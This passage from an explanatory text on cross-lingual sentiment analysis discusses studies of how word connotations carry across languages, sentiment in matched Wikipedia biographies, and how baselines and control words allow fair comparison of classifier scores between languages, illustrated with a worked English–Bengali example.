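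Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence, the contrast between positive and negative, is largely shared across languages, while arousal and dominance differ more. That holds for English and Polish, but between Polish and French, valence is no more similar than arousal. However, the French word list is much shorter, and a direction estimated from about 1,000 words is less exact, which would lower all the French figures.

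The researchers also looked for the words that accounted for the differences. Stirring words tended to concern violence and illness in Polish, leisure and bright colours in English, and family and inner feelings in French. The researchers treat these patterns as hypotheses, which is sensible because several groups of words consisted of Polish towns, American counties or surnames from Quebec. One English group contained "unblocked" and "indeffed", jargon that Wikipedia editors use when they ban someone. Such differences come from the texts used to train the embeddings and are weak evidence of how English speakers feel.

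Park and colleagues reached a similar result by another route. They had people in the United States, Russia and South America judge common verbs in short contexts from news articles. For verbs that also appeared in the English data, they measured how often a translated English score differed from the local one, after native speakers had removed doubtful translations. Some mismatch would occur even without translation, because a verb's average score doesn't fit every context. The first figure in each cell is that mismatch within the language, and the second is the mismatch with the translated score:

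| | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's feeling about the subject | 18% / 22% | 30% / 35% |
| Writer's feeling about the object | 24% / 30% | 30% / 37% |
| Power of the subject over the object | 25% / 38% | 27% / 51% |
| How active the subject is | 31% / 51% | 35% / 48% |

Translation added only 3 to 7 percentage points of mismatch for sentiment, but 13 to 24 for power and activity. These figures are rough because the two measurements cover different numbers of verbs and agreement between annotators was low. Still, two quite different methods suggest that positive and negative feelings carry over between languages better than other parts of a word's connotation. A large difference in an ordinary word's sentiment between two languages is therefore more likely to be a mistake than a real cultural difference. Neither study looked separately at the names of religions or parties, where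 speakers probably differ most.

Sometimes the texts themselves differ between languages, and a system should report that difference. Park and colleagues collected the Wikipedia biographies of 1,340 LGBT people in English, Russian and Spanish. They matched each person with a similar person who isn't LGBT, using the categories that Wikipedia editors assign. They compared each biography with its match in the same language because lower scores in Russian than in English could otherwise be due to Russian verbs being more negative in general.

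In English, LGBT people came across more positively than the people they were matched with, and in Russian more negatively. In Spanish they also came across more negatively, but most of the differences were not significant. This pattern fits surveys in which acceptance of LGBT people was much higher in the United States than in Russia, but with only three languages, many other explanations would fit too.

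A passage can score lower because it describes terrible events, even if its writer isn't hostile. The Russian article on the activist Cleve Jones described how, after he announced that he was HIV-positive, he received threats and two men tried to kill him. The English article mentioned his diagnosis but not the attack. The attack justifies the Russian passage's negative score, but the passage may well win Jones more sympathy than the English one. The classifiers were also weak, with F1 scores of about 50 out of 100. Park and colleagues recommend using them to find articles worth reading rather than to draw conclusions.

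### How to compare languages

Raw sentiment scores from two languages shouldn't be compared. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) follows this rule in its study of 6.8 million tweets about AI tools in 14 languages. It uses a separate classifier for each language and scores 50,000 random tweets per language as a baseline. On a scale from −1 to 1, the baselines range from −0.277 in Spanish to 0.531 in Dutch. Most of a difference that large probably comes from the classifiers, though Dutch speakers may be a little more cheerful on Twitter.

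The baseline can reverse a conclusion, as it does for tweets about AI image generators:

| | Image generators | Random tweets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.140 | 0.379 | −0.239 |
| Spanish | −0.110 | −0.277 | +0.167 |

Russian speakers liked image generators more than Spanish speakers did according to the raw sentiment scores, but less when those scores were compared with how each classifier scores ordinary tweets.

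Random tweets are a reasonable baseline for a topic. For a sensitive word, the baseline should be a control word in the same sentences and the same language. In this invented example, a tester uses one multilingual model on matched sentences in English and Bengali:

| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about a mosque | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| The same sentences about a library | 0.30 | −0.10 |
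| Score gap | −0.20 | −0.08 |

The model seems to score Bengali text lower than English text in general. Mosques score 0.28 lower in Bengali, and libraries score 0.40 lower. The gap between mosque and library is therefore larger in English, even though the raw score for mosques is lower in Bengali.

Subtracting the control corrects for a model that scores everything in a language too low, but not for one whose scores in a language are too close together, as happens on average when a model makes many reversals. To check for this, the tester can have the model score clearly positive and clearly negative sentences in both languages. Suppose the scores for these two kinds of sentence differ by 1.60 in English but only 0.64 in Bengali. The gap is then 12.5% of the model's working range in both English (0.20/1.60) and Bengali (0.08/0.64), so the model is equally biased in both languages relative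 to that range.

If "library" is used as a control word and libraries have a warmer connotation in one language, the gap between the control and the sensitive words will look larger in that language. A tester should therefore use several controls and have speakers of each language choose them.

A gap that is significant in one language but not in another doesn't prove that the languages differ. With 20 word pairs per language and the same spread as in the earlier example, each gap has a 95% interval of about ±0.14. If the gap is −0.16 in English and −0.10 in Bengali, only the English gap is significant. But the difference between them is 0.06, with an interval of about ±0.19 because it includes the sampling error of both gaps. The data would fit equal bias in the two languages, or a larger bias in either.
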